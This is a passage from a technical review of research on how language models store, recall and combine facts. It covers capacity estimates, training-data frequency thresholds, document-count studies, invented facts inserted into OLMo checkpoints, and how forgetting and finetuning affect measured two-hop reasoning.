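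Later estimates of the ceiling differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure from Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. At 3.6 bits, the 10 million facts would fit into about 56 million parameters. But that figure is for memorisation in general, not specifically for facts that a model can retrieve from a name. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for random sequences stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's number but is only weak support for it, because it is a lower bound and random sequences are not facts either. All of these figures are for storage, and experiments with knowledge graphs give a much lower figure per parameter for reasoning over stored facts.

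At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Real models of that size still miss many obscure facts, so storage capacity can't be their only limit.

### Facts mixed with other text

Other training data can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from filler describing 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the filler cut storage of the useful facts by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, storage was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no filler. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people caused no loss. Putting a special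 marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used real web text as the filler. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, with biographies of 320,000 people making up between 10% and 40% of the mixture. With the share held fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, but accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60% above a certain model size. This threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

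Accuracy jumped in the same way when model size stayed fixed and the share of biographies in the training text varied. A 70-million-parameter model stayed near zero until biographies made up more than a quarter of the text. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many people to learn went from near zero at a 30% share to 80% accuracy at 40%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Yet by the 2-bit rule the model could store 140 million bits, and all 320,000 biographies together contain less than 20 million if each holds about as many bits as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's.

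Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it wherever it lowers the prediction loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with size as A/N^α, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The last bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/N^(α+1). A bit spent on a fact lowers it by an amount proportional to r, the rate at which the fact appears per token. The fact is worth storing only if the second amount is larger, which gives a minimum rate

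r_min ∝ 1/N^(α+1).

Larger models gain less from devoting more capacity to web text, so they learn rarer facts. To test the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies very unequal frequencies and looked for the rarest ones that models of each size had learned. The measured exponent was 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At 1.15, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar relationship in released models, using page views as a rough measure of how often the training data mentions something.

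This complicates the idea that learning depends on the number of exposures. A fact's exposures double if it appears twice as often in the training data or if training lasts twice as long. When a model trains only on facts, the two have the same effect. When the facts are mixed with other data, a fact whose frequency is below the threshold may stay unlearned however long training lasts, whereas a modest increase in its frequency can be enough for the model to learn it. Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of 1.28 million biographies that a 410-million-parameter model was failing to learn. The remaining biographies then appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

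If two models are trained on the same text and only the larger one is above the threshold, its two-hop accuracy could jump through better recall alone. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, the jumps are probably less sharp in practice because real text contains many kinds of facts with different thresholds.

### Operations on stored facts

Out-of-context reasoning requires models to use facts as well as recall them, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether they can in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. They started with a model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, which could state nearly everyone's birth month and 98% of majors. They finetuned it on questions that require one small operation and tested it on people who had not appeared in those questions. To order the 100 majors, they gave each an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99.

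The middle columns show accuracy when the model had to answer immediately, after finetuning on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people. The last column shows accuracy when the model wrote down the month or major before answering.

| Question | Guessing | 10,000 people | 50,000 people | 50,000 people, fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
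| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's score modulo 5? | 20.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The model can recall the fact in every row, so the failures come from using it without first stating it. More finetuning examples helped considerably with months, although 10,000 should already be far more than enough to learn which of 12 months are even. They hardly helped with 100 majors. The model had learned the scores, since it could give a person's full score 91.7% of the time without first naming the major. So it could attach a new label to a stored fact, but it could not reliably do arithmetic with that label or compare two such labels.

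Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model about 5.5 times larger, pretrained on biographies of 5 million people with practically unlimited rewordings. After more than 2.5 million finetuning examples, it still compared people's majors barely better than chance. Adding examples with the fact written out did not much improve the answers it gave without writing out the fact.

They conclude that such limits may be inherent to this kind of model and hard to overcome by scaling up. This goes beyond what their controlled experiments show, since the largest model in them had well under a billion parameters. Their evidence from large models is a test of the 2023 version of GPT-4, which could state celebrities' birth dates almost perfectly. When asked directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for births between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for births between 1900 and 1910. Nobody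 outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and the model is now very old.

Models failed most clearly on questions that gave a person's attributes and asked for the name. The biographies always began with the name, and even models that could give every attribute of a named person had close to zero accuracy on these reversed questions. Accuracy stayed there with larger models and with 50 times as many people, but rose when the biographies were rewritten to put some of the attributes before the name.

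## Counting how often a fact appears in real training data

Allen-Zhu and Li knew how many exposures each fact got because they generated the training text themselves. For a model trained on web text, researchers have to search the text and count each fact's appearances, which they can do only if the developer has published the text. EleutherAI published the Pile, the corpus behind the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI published the corpora behind its OLMo models.

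### Pairs of names as a stand-in for facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how often a fact appears by counting the documents that mention a pair of names. Searching for one particular sentence would miss most statements of the fact, because writers can word it in many ways. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

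To count how often a fact appears, the researchers ran an entity linker, software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They ran the same software on the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and dropped any question whose two entities never shared a document because they thought this was probably a linking error. Their results therefore don't cover facts that never appear in the corpora.

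A document can contain both names without stating the fact. For example, a page may say who designed the Chrysler Building without saying that it was once the tallest brick building in the world. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a model could learn the fact from about 330 of every 1,000 documents counted.

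The count also misses documents that state the fact using a nickname or a pronoun. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of an article about the American football player Josh Allen, which calls his team "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and elsewhere uses "Buffalo" for the city. They annotated all of English Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks, an entity linker and software that works out what pronouns and phrases refer to. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity using these annotations mentioned it. As the search went deeper, the figure fell to 84% for a plain search on the exact name and to 27% for one that included aliases and ignored capital letters, so adding aliases to a simple search can make the count worse.

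None of these counts distinguishes a paraphrase from a copy, though the biography experiments suggest that the difference matters a great deal.

Counting only one of the two names is easier but less informative. Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts correlate with accuracy overall, because famous names appear alongside other names in more documents. The correlation disappeared among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

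But the best count may depend on what one wants to predict. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) counted names in the training data of OLMo 3 7B and compared the counts with how well a linear formula can read a type of fact out of the model's internal state. The answer's count had a correlation of 0.57 with this measure, the shared count 0.46 and the subject's count 0.14. However, the model may still fail to recall a fact when asked, even if the fact is easy to read out this way.

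### Accuracy, document counts and a retraining test

On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant training documents to above 55% for those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

Accuracy rose much more slowly with the number of relevant documents in small models. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, so the smaller model must have scored below 25%. Even with that many documents, it did no better than the large model did with about ten.

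Questions about rare facts were, if anything, easier than other questions when the relevant text was available. Kandpal and colleagues gave people that text, and they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. GPT-Neo models also did better on questions about rarer facts when the prompt contained the right Wikipedia paragraph.

This is still a correlation, so Kandpal and colleagues ran a retraining experiment to test whether it is causal. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, an open web corpus. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model of the same size on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

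This is good evidence that documents mentioning both entities improve recall. It is weaker evidence that statements of the fact itself do, since the deleted pages also contained much else about Dante and Florence. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the affected questions, though comparing them with unaffected questions would have been a better check. They also tested only one model size, so the results can't show whether larger models need fewer documents.

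### Early disagreement about size and rare facts

To study the effect of model size, Kandpal and colleagues looked at Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that matching human performance or a strong system trained for the task would take over 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, and they note that the answer varies between models and datasets. Neither number is reliable as a forecast, but accuracy on rare facts did improve steadily with model size.

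Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, concluded that making a model larger hardly helps it answer questions about unpopular subjects. They created PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on facts in the database Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models from three families. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a GPT-3 model scored 19%. Most of the improvement with size came on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 views a month.

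Some of that 15% comes from guessing. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often gave the most common answer, such as "red" when asked for a colour, or guessed a person's nationality from the name. Lucky guesses keep scores on obscure subjects above zero even when a model doesn't know the answers, which makes small gains in knowledge harder to see. The comparison may also have understated the performance of the largest models, because the GPT-3 prompts left out worked examples to save money, while the prompts for the other models contained 15.

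Page views are also a rough proxy. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures on their own models, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. The models in these two early studies are now very old. The disagreement between the studies is more useful than their scores because it has recurred in later work with better counts.

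### Counts in open corpora since 2025

Recent studies have also found that models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall at six points in OLMo's training and across many languages. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted only documents that a language model judged to support the answer. It found that nanochat, an openly trained model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones.

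Two studies held the training text fixed and varied model size. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on facts with fewer shared passages. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), found nearly the opposite. They trained a smaller and a larger model of each of four network designs on Wikipedia, and counted an appearance of a fact whenever one sentence contained both of its entities. The table gives each pair's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, with the smaller model first.

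| Design | Parameters (millions) | Facts in fewer than 1,024 sentences | Facts in 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| LLaMA | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

All four designs gained 2 to 4 points on the rarer facts, while on the frequent ones two improved and two got worse.

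The studies conflict partly because they use "rare" and "frequent" differently. A fact that appears in 500 sentences is rare in one study and would probably be frequent in the other. The S-shaped recall curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 models explains much of the rest. On this curve, the gain from extra size is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current recall quality. With their fitted values, recall quality rises at a rate of about 37 points per tenfold increase in parameters when q is 50%, but only about 7 points when q is 5% or 95%. Gottesman and colleagues' rarest facts were near the bottom of the curve, where no model in their range could recall much, and Christoph and colleagues' most frequent facts were near the top. Size helps most with facts near the middle of the curve, and as models grow, the facts in the middle are ones that appear less often in the training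 data.

Smith and colleagues' data provide direct evidence of that shift. The median citation count was 2,419 for the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly and 806 for those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled correctly.

A larger model can make up for some rarity, but estimates of how much vary widely. In Smith and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase in parameters offsets a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of scholarly works on a topic. The BLOOM scores above imply that it offsets at least a 40-fold drop in documents, and Gu and colleagues' measured exponent implies a 14-fold drop in how often a fact appears. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first is inflated because it uses counts of works on a topic instead of mentions of a fact.

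Even at that generous rate, a model would have to be impractically large to recall the most obscure facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on references about climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic.

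More training text can help where more parameters do not. At around 1 billion parameters, Gottesman and colleagues' model answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, while OLMo-2-1B answered 13.9%, nearly twice as many. Most of the difference came from rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues' model was trained on at most 22 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-1B on about 4 trillion. The comparison is loose because OLMo-2-1B was also trained on web pages, mathematics and code, not just Wikipedia.

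In the strongest models, storing facts may no longer be the main problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has encoded a fact from whether it can recall the fact directly, without thinking first. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the most popular fifth of facts and 94.5% of the least popular fifth, but the gap in direct recall of the encoded facts was far larger. The encoding gap was much wider in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, than in Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper concludes that greater size mainly improves encoding. The recall gap matters for two-hop questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, since they depend on direct recall.

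### Capacity and interference

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why extra parameters could matter most for rare items. They begin with a limit that follows from loss formulas such as Hoffmann and colleagues'. Even with unlimited text, a small model's loss includes a term A/N^α that depends on its size N. A larger compute-optimal model has the corresponding term for its own size, plus a term for finite data. When the exponents for size and data, α and β, are equal, these two terms are equal and add up to 2A/N^α, where N is the larger model's size. The small model can therefore catch up only if the larger one is less than 2^(1/α) times its size, or about 4.5 times at α = 0.46, the value Huang and colleagues use.

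To find out what the small model misses, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 artificial prediction tasks, some common and some rare. Each task has several features to learn, and a network of width N has room for N features in total. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility,

utility = (how often the task appears) × (how much the feature reduces the error on that task).

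Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both the successive features are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature. The same reasoning applies to Gu and colleagues' minimum rate for facts. Here too, training for ten times as many steps left the losses unchanged.

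The second part of the explanation is interference. A small network learns something each time it trains on the rare task, but updates from the common tasks then overwrite it. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak, and what it learned about the rare task lasts until that task appears again. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for many steps, up to 1,280 in one case, and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned from each batch but then lost what they had learned, while wide networks kept it and added to it with later batches.

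They then trained OLMo models, from about 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with examples of an invented task mixed in. In one task, 100 random words have a hidden order, and each example gives two words and a label for whether the first comes before the second. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half. The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at much lower frequencies, and they labeled unseen pairs correctly, which required working out the order.

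Unlike the others here, this experiment goes beyond recall. It requires models to infer a hidden rule from scattered examples, with the data held fixed. All but the smallest model had 16 layers, so the improvement among the larger ones came from width. That counts against the idea that depth alone explains why larger models did better in the chatbot tests, though the tasks are very different.

The interference also appeared in these models. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the invented task, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch in the model they call 20M, but was almost zero in the one with about 1 billion parameters. Bunching the examples together also made learning worse at the same overall frequency, so learning depends on the spacing of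 exposures, which document counts don't measure.

The invented tasks are short strings of three words, and it is not yet known whether natural facts compete for space in the model in the same way. All model sizes used the same initial learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Huang and colleagues also point out that making a task more frequent might teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

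### What better recall does to two-hop accuracy

Apart from that experiment, these studies mostly measure recall of single facts, which is only one factor in two-hop accuracy. Suppose an older model recalls each fact 50% of the time and a newer one 80%, the two recalls are independent, and both models have a composition rate of 40%, with no shortcuts. Two-hop accuracy then rises from 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 25.6%. Improving only the older model's composition rate would raise its accuracy to at most 25%, because it recalls both facts for only a quarter of the questions.

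The assumption that a model recalls the two facts independently is doubtful, because both may concern obscure people, in which case a model tends to recall both or neither. If it always recalls both or neither, accuracy rises from 20% to 32%, a factor of 1.6. The factor is the same if one fact is so famous that both models always recall it and only recall of the other improves. To predict the effect of better recall, a researcher therefore needs to count how often each of the two facts in a question appears in the training data. Ideally, the researcher would also count the documents that mention the first entity together with the final answer, since those can provide a shortcut.

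## Invented facts inserted into partly trained models

Researchers who count documents can't control how often a fact appears on the web, and biography experiments usually require training small models from scratch. A compromise is to take a checkpoint, a copy of a model that its developer saved partway through pretraining, and resume training with a few invented passages mixed into the ordinary text. Researchers can then study a real model whose size and number of training tokens are known, while controlling how often the new facts appear in its training data.

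Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, so they could vary model size or the amount of earlier training while keeping exposure to the new facts the same.

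### The passages and the probes

GPT-4 wrote 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that do not exist. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, with Zorgon as prime minister and Calidus as his deputy. The models trained on 40 of the passages ten times in identical wording, on another 40 ten times with different wording each time, and on the last 40 only once.

The ten exposures came 100 training steps apart. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so a model trained on about 420 million tokens of mostly ordinary text between exposures. After 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 without the passages, to show how quickly the models forgot the new facts.

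Each passage has 15 probes, sentences whose last few words the model has to predict. Five are copied word for word from the passage, five reword those sentences, and five are meant to require combining facts from several sentences.

The combination probes are easier than that sounds. According to the passage, Mars's democratic system was in a transitory phase and picked up speed under the new government. One probe merely rewords that sentence to say that the government expedited the transitory phase of the "Martian democratic system". Another tests whether the model knows which moon of Mars took part in a diplomatic initiative, and Mars has only two. Even when a probe draws on two sentences, both come from the same passage, so the model always read the two facts together. This makes the probes much easier than two-hop questions about facts from separate documents.

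### Measuring gain and forgetting

Write ℓ for the log probability that a model gives to the missing words. The effect of an exposure builds up over several steps because the optimiser averages recent updates, so Chang and colleagues looked for the highest value of ℓ in the next 50 steps:

immediate gain = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure).

A gain of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. To track forgetting, they measured how much of the total improvement was left t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

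retained share = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before any exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before any exposure)].

The retained share falls in roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t. The slope of this line, called the decay constant, is the share lost each time t grows tenfold. With a decay constant of 0.25, a model loses a quarter of the original improvement between step 10 and step 100, and the same amount again between step 100 and step 1,000.

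The first exposure gave the largest gain, and later ones gave roughly equal gains. So a model learns a fact in small steps and partly forgets it between exposures.

### Larger models and longer-trained models

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model on all three schedules. Chang and colleagues compared the models at 500 billion training tokens and used the same learning rate for both. They mention no exception for the combination probes, but they report the gains only in charts.

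More pretraining did not have this effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, on any type of probe. Chang and colleagues conclude that extra data helps mainly by exposing a model to more facts more often, rather than by improving how well it learns from each exposure.

Developers lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and the smaller updates could hide an improved ability to learn. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 0.00028 at the early checkpoint to 0.0001 at the late one. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one constant rate for all three checkpoints, and gains still did not improve with more pretraining. To save computing time, they ran this test in batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048.

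The table gives the 7-billion model's decay constants at the early, middle and late checkpoints, in that order.

| Probe | Wording of the ten exposures | Normal learning rates | Constant learning rate, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | Identical | 0.26, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Exact sentence | Varied | 0.20, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Reworded | Identical | 0.24, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.30 |
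| Reworded | Varied | 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 |
| Combination | Identical | 0.18, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.25 |
| Combination | Varied | 0.14, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.22 |

With the normal learning rates and identical wording, the late checkpoint forgets most slowly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate, since the advantage disappears at a constant learning rate. That is right for exact sentences, which the late checkpoint then forgets fastest. But on the combination probes, the late checkpoint still forgets most slowly at the constant learning rate, with 0.22 against 0.30 for varied wording. This may be a real benefit of more pretraining that appears only when a model has to combine facts, or it may be noise, since the trend does not appear in another set of small-batch runs at the normal learning rates.

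The 1-billion-parameter model is another exception to the finding that more tokens do not help. At 168 billion tokens it learned so erratically that Chang and colleagues could not fit most of its forgetting curves, but at 494 billion tokens it behaved much like the larger model. They suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can learn facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more.

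Size made less difference to forgetting than to learning. With identical wording, the middle checkpoints of the two models had nearly the same decay constants, 0.24 and 0.25 on exact sentences and 0.19 and 0.20 on combination. With varied wording, the larger model forgot more slowly on all three types of probe (0.15 against 0.19 on combination). However, the smaller model's normal learning rate was 60% higher at that stage, and Chang and colleagues describe matching the learning rates only when measuring immediate gains.

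Chang and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to the point where none of the improvement would remain. For reworded probes after identical exposures, that point is about 95 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 39 billion for the 1-billion-parameter model. A fact that appears less than once in that many tokens would fade completely between exposures, and training for longer would not help. This is consistent with the minimum rate that Gu and colleagues found by a different method. The estimates are shaky because Chang and colleagues followed the forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens.

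### Exact repeats did almost as well as paraphrases

In the chatbot and biography experiments, models that saw only one wording could hardly use what they had memorised. In this experiment, identical passages produced larger immediate gains than varied ones on all three types of probe, including combination. But the models forgot the identical passages faster, and by step 2,000 the improvement was about the same under both schedules. The gap between exact and reworded sentences was wide after identical exposures, and varied wording mostly closed it.

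Even the finding that models forget repeated passages faster than reworded ones is not robust. It holds for the 7-billion-parameter model at its early and middle checkpoints under normal training. But in the right-hand column of the table, which shows training with small batches, varied wording has no consistent advantage, and at the middle checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model it does slightly worse. The schedules also used different passages, so a few easily learned ones could have affected the comparison.

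A difference in prior training may explain the contrast with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained only on biographies, and varied texts about some people were enough to make facts about other people usable. An OLMo checkpoint has already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, so it may be able to use a fact that appears in only one form. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that models can generalise from facts they first memorised by rote and that deeper memorisation led to better generalisation.

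The chatbot result is harder to explain, since GPT-3 was also a pretrained model and 300 identical sentences had almost no effect on it. Perhaps the tests explain the difference. A reworded probe checks for the same words in a slightly different sentence, whereas a chatbot test requires the model to act on a description. The passages are also long enough to mention the same entity many times, in different sentences. *FictionalQA* (2025), which trains models on documents about invented events, likewise finds that models may memorise a text under different conditions from those in which they learn its facts, and that they may not learn a fact fastest from its plainest statement.

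### Probabilities and correct answers

Chang and colleagues never asked a model to answer a question, which they list as a limitation. If exposure raises the probability of the right name from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the natural log of the probability rises by 2.3, but the model will still almost always produce a different answer. A model that gains more per exposure needs fewer exposures to reach a correct answer only if it starts from about the same probability as the model it is compared with.

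Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did count correct answers. They trained OLMo-2 models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters from scratch and inserted texts about invented entities into the pretraining data. The main model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm checked how well this model knew the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the data. At the end of training, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. The other models were trained with the same adjustments. Smaller models were less accurate, though even the smallest answered some questions correctly. This supports the size effect with a better measure, but the adjustments were based on the main model's progress and may have suited the other models less well.

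*Hubble* (2025) goes further by covering every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two training lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens), with and without inserted text. Further runs vary the wording and timing of the insertions. Two more models have about 1 billion parameters, one with half the usual number of layers and the other with double. *Hubble* uses these models to study memorisation, so its results do not settle how size and data affect reasoning.

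Three stages of one training run are also weak evidence for claims about pretraining in general. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. During training, the models in that paper switch back and forth between different ways of answering, such as treating facts about a person as disconnected or as one coherent persona. Two neighbouring checkpoints can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with how much text the model was trained on.

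### When more pretraining makes later learning worse

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, also used OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters. But they continued training on biomedical abstracts instead of the usual mixture, inserting 130 passages from the same collection ten times each. Later checkpoints learned the new facts less well and lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining did best overall after this training.

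Kim and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store much of the network's knowledge. Later checkpoints rely on fewer of the stored vectors in these layers, so new facts may keep overwriting the same ones. When the researchers boosted the least active half of these vectors in the final checkpoint, that checkpoint learned more and forgot less, although it still did not match the halfway checkpoints.

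This conflicts with Chang and colleagues, who found no change in learning. The two teams measured gains differently, and Kim and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the end of pretraining, well past 1.5 trillion tokens. Switching a model to unfamiliar text may disturb it more than its usual data does. Apart from the unstable early checkpoint, neither team found that a longer-trained model of a given size gains more from each exposure.

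In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with ordinary finetuning. Before finetuning, OLMo-1B kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction finetuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version did about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues tuned the finetuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the drop.

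The decline seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline starts.

The OLMo checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so Springer and colleagues also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models trained on more text. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models, and on some tasks performance still declined with more pretraining even when the learning rate was tuned.

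A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns strong patterns in the data first and weaker ones later, and each pattern it has learned is another thing that noise can spoil. If the network has width d and the noise has size γ, then learning the n-th pattern, of strength σₙ, changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ.

Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², this is positive, so learning them makes the disturbed network worse.

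### What this means for tests that add facts by finetuning

Neither the benchmarks nor the noise experiments test whether a model can reason with new facts. But if finetuning also does more damage to longer-trained models in tests like the chatbot experiments, those tests could understate the benefit of more pretraining data. A longer-trained model might know more calling codes and still score lower as Aardvark because finetuning damaged more of what it knew.

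The bias could also exaggerate the effect of size. When every model in a family is trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest gets the most tokens per parameter. In the chatbot experiments, the smallest GPT-3 model had been trained on hundreds of times as much text per parameter as the largest, and it probably also had the highest finetuning learning rate. But its training data came to fewer than 1,000 tokens per parameter, well below the level at which OLMo-1B's performance began to decline, so the bias may have had little effect on those results. The bias is a bigger concern for today's small models, which developers train on far more text.

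Questions that link a newly taught fact to an older one are especially vulnerable to forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that finetuning on unknown facts makes models forget facts they knew before. A model could therefore learn the new fact perfectly and still fail the question because the old fact has become harder to recall. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that this forgetting can be temporary. Recall of old facts collapsed when finetuning on new ones began, then recovered as it continued, although the model never saw the old facts again. A test's result may therefore depend on when the experimenters stop training.

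Testers can check for this by asking about the old facts again after finetuning. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) does something similar for models that continue pretraining on newer text. It counts questions that go from wrong to right separately from those that go from right to wrong, and it tries between two and nine learning rates for each model. A comparison of model sizes or checkpoints that used one learning rate throughout and reported only the final score could make damage from finetuning look like a difference in reasoning.

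## Knowledge graphs: the smallest model that reasons as well as a larger one

Training small models from scratch avoids the damage that finetuning can do to older facts. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* to study reasoning that combines several stored facts. They call this kind of out-of-context reasoning "implicit reasoning". They later changed their main claim about larger models and published the revised paper at ICML 2026 as *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*.

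### Missing links

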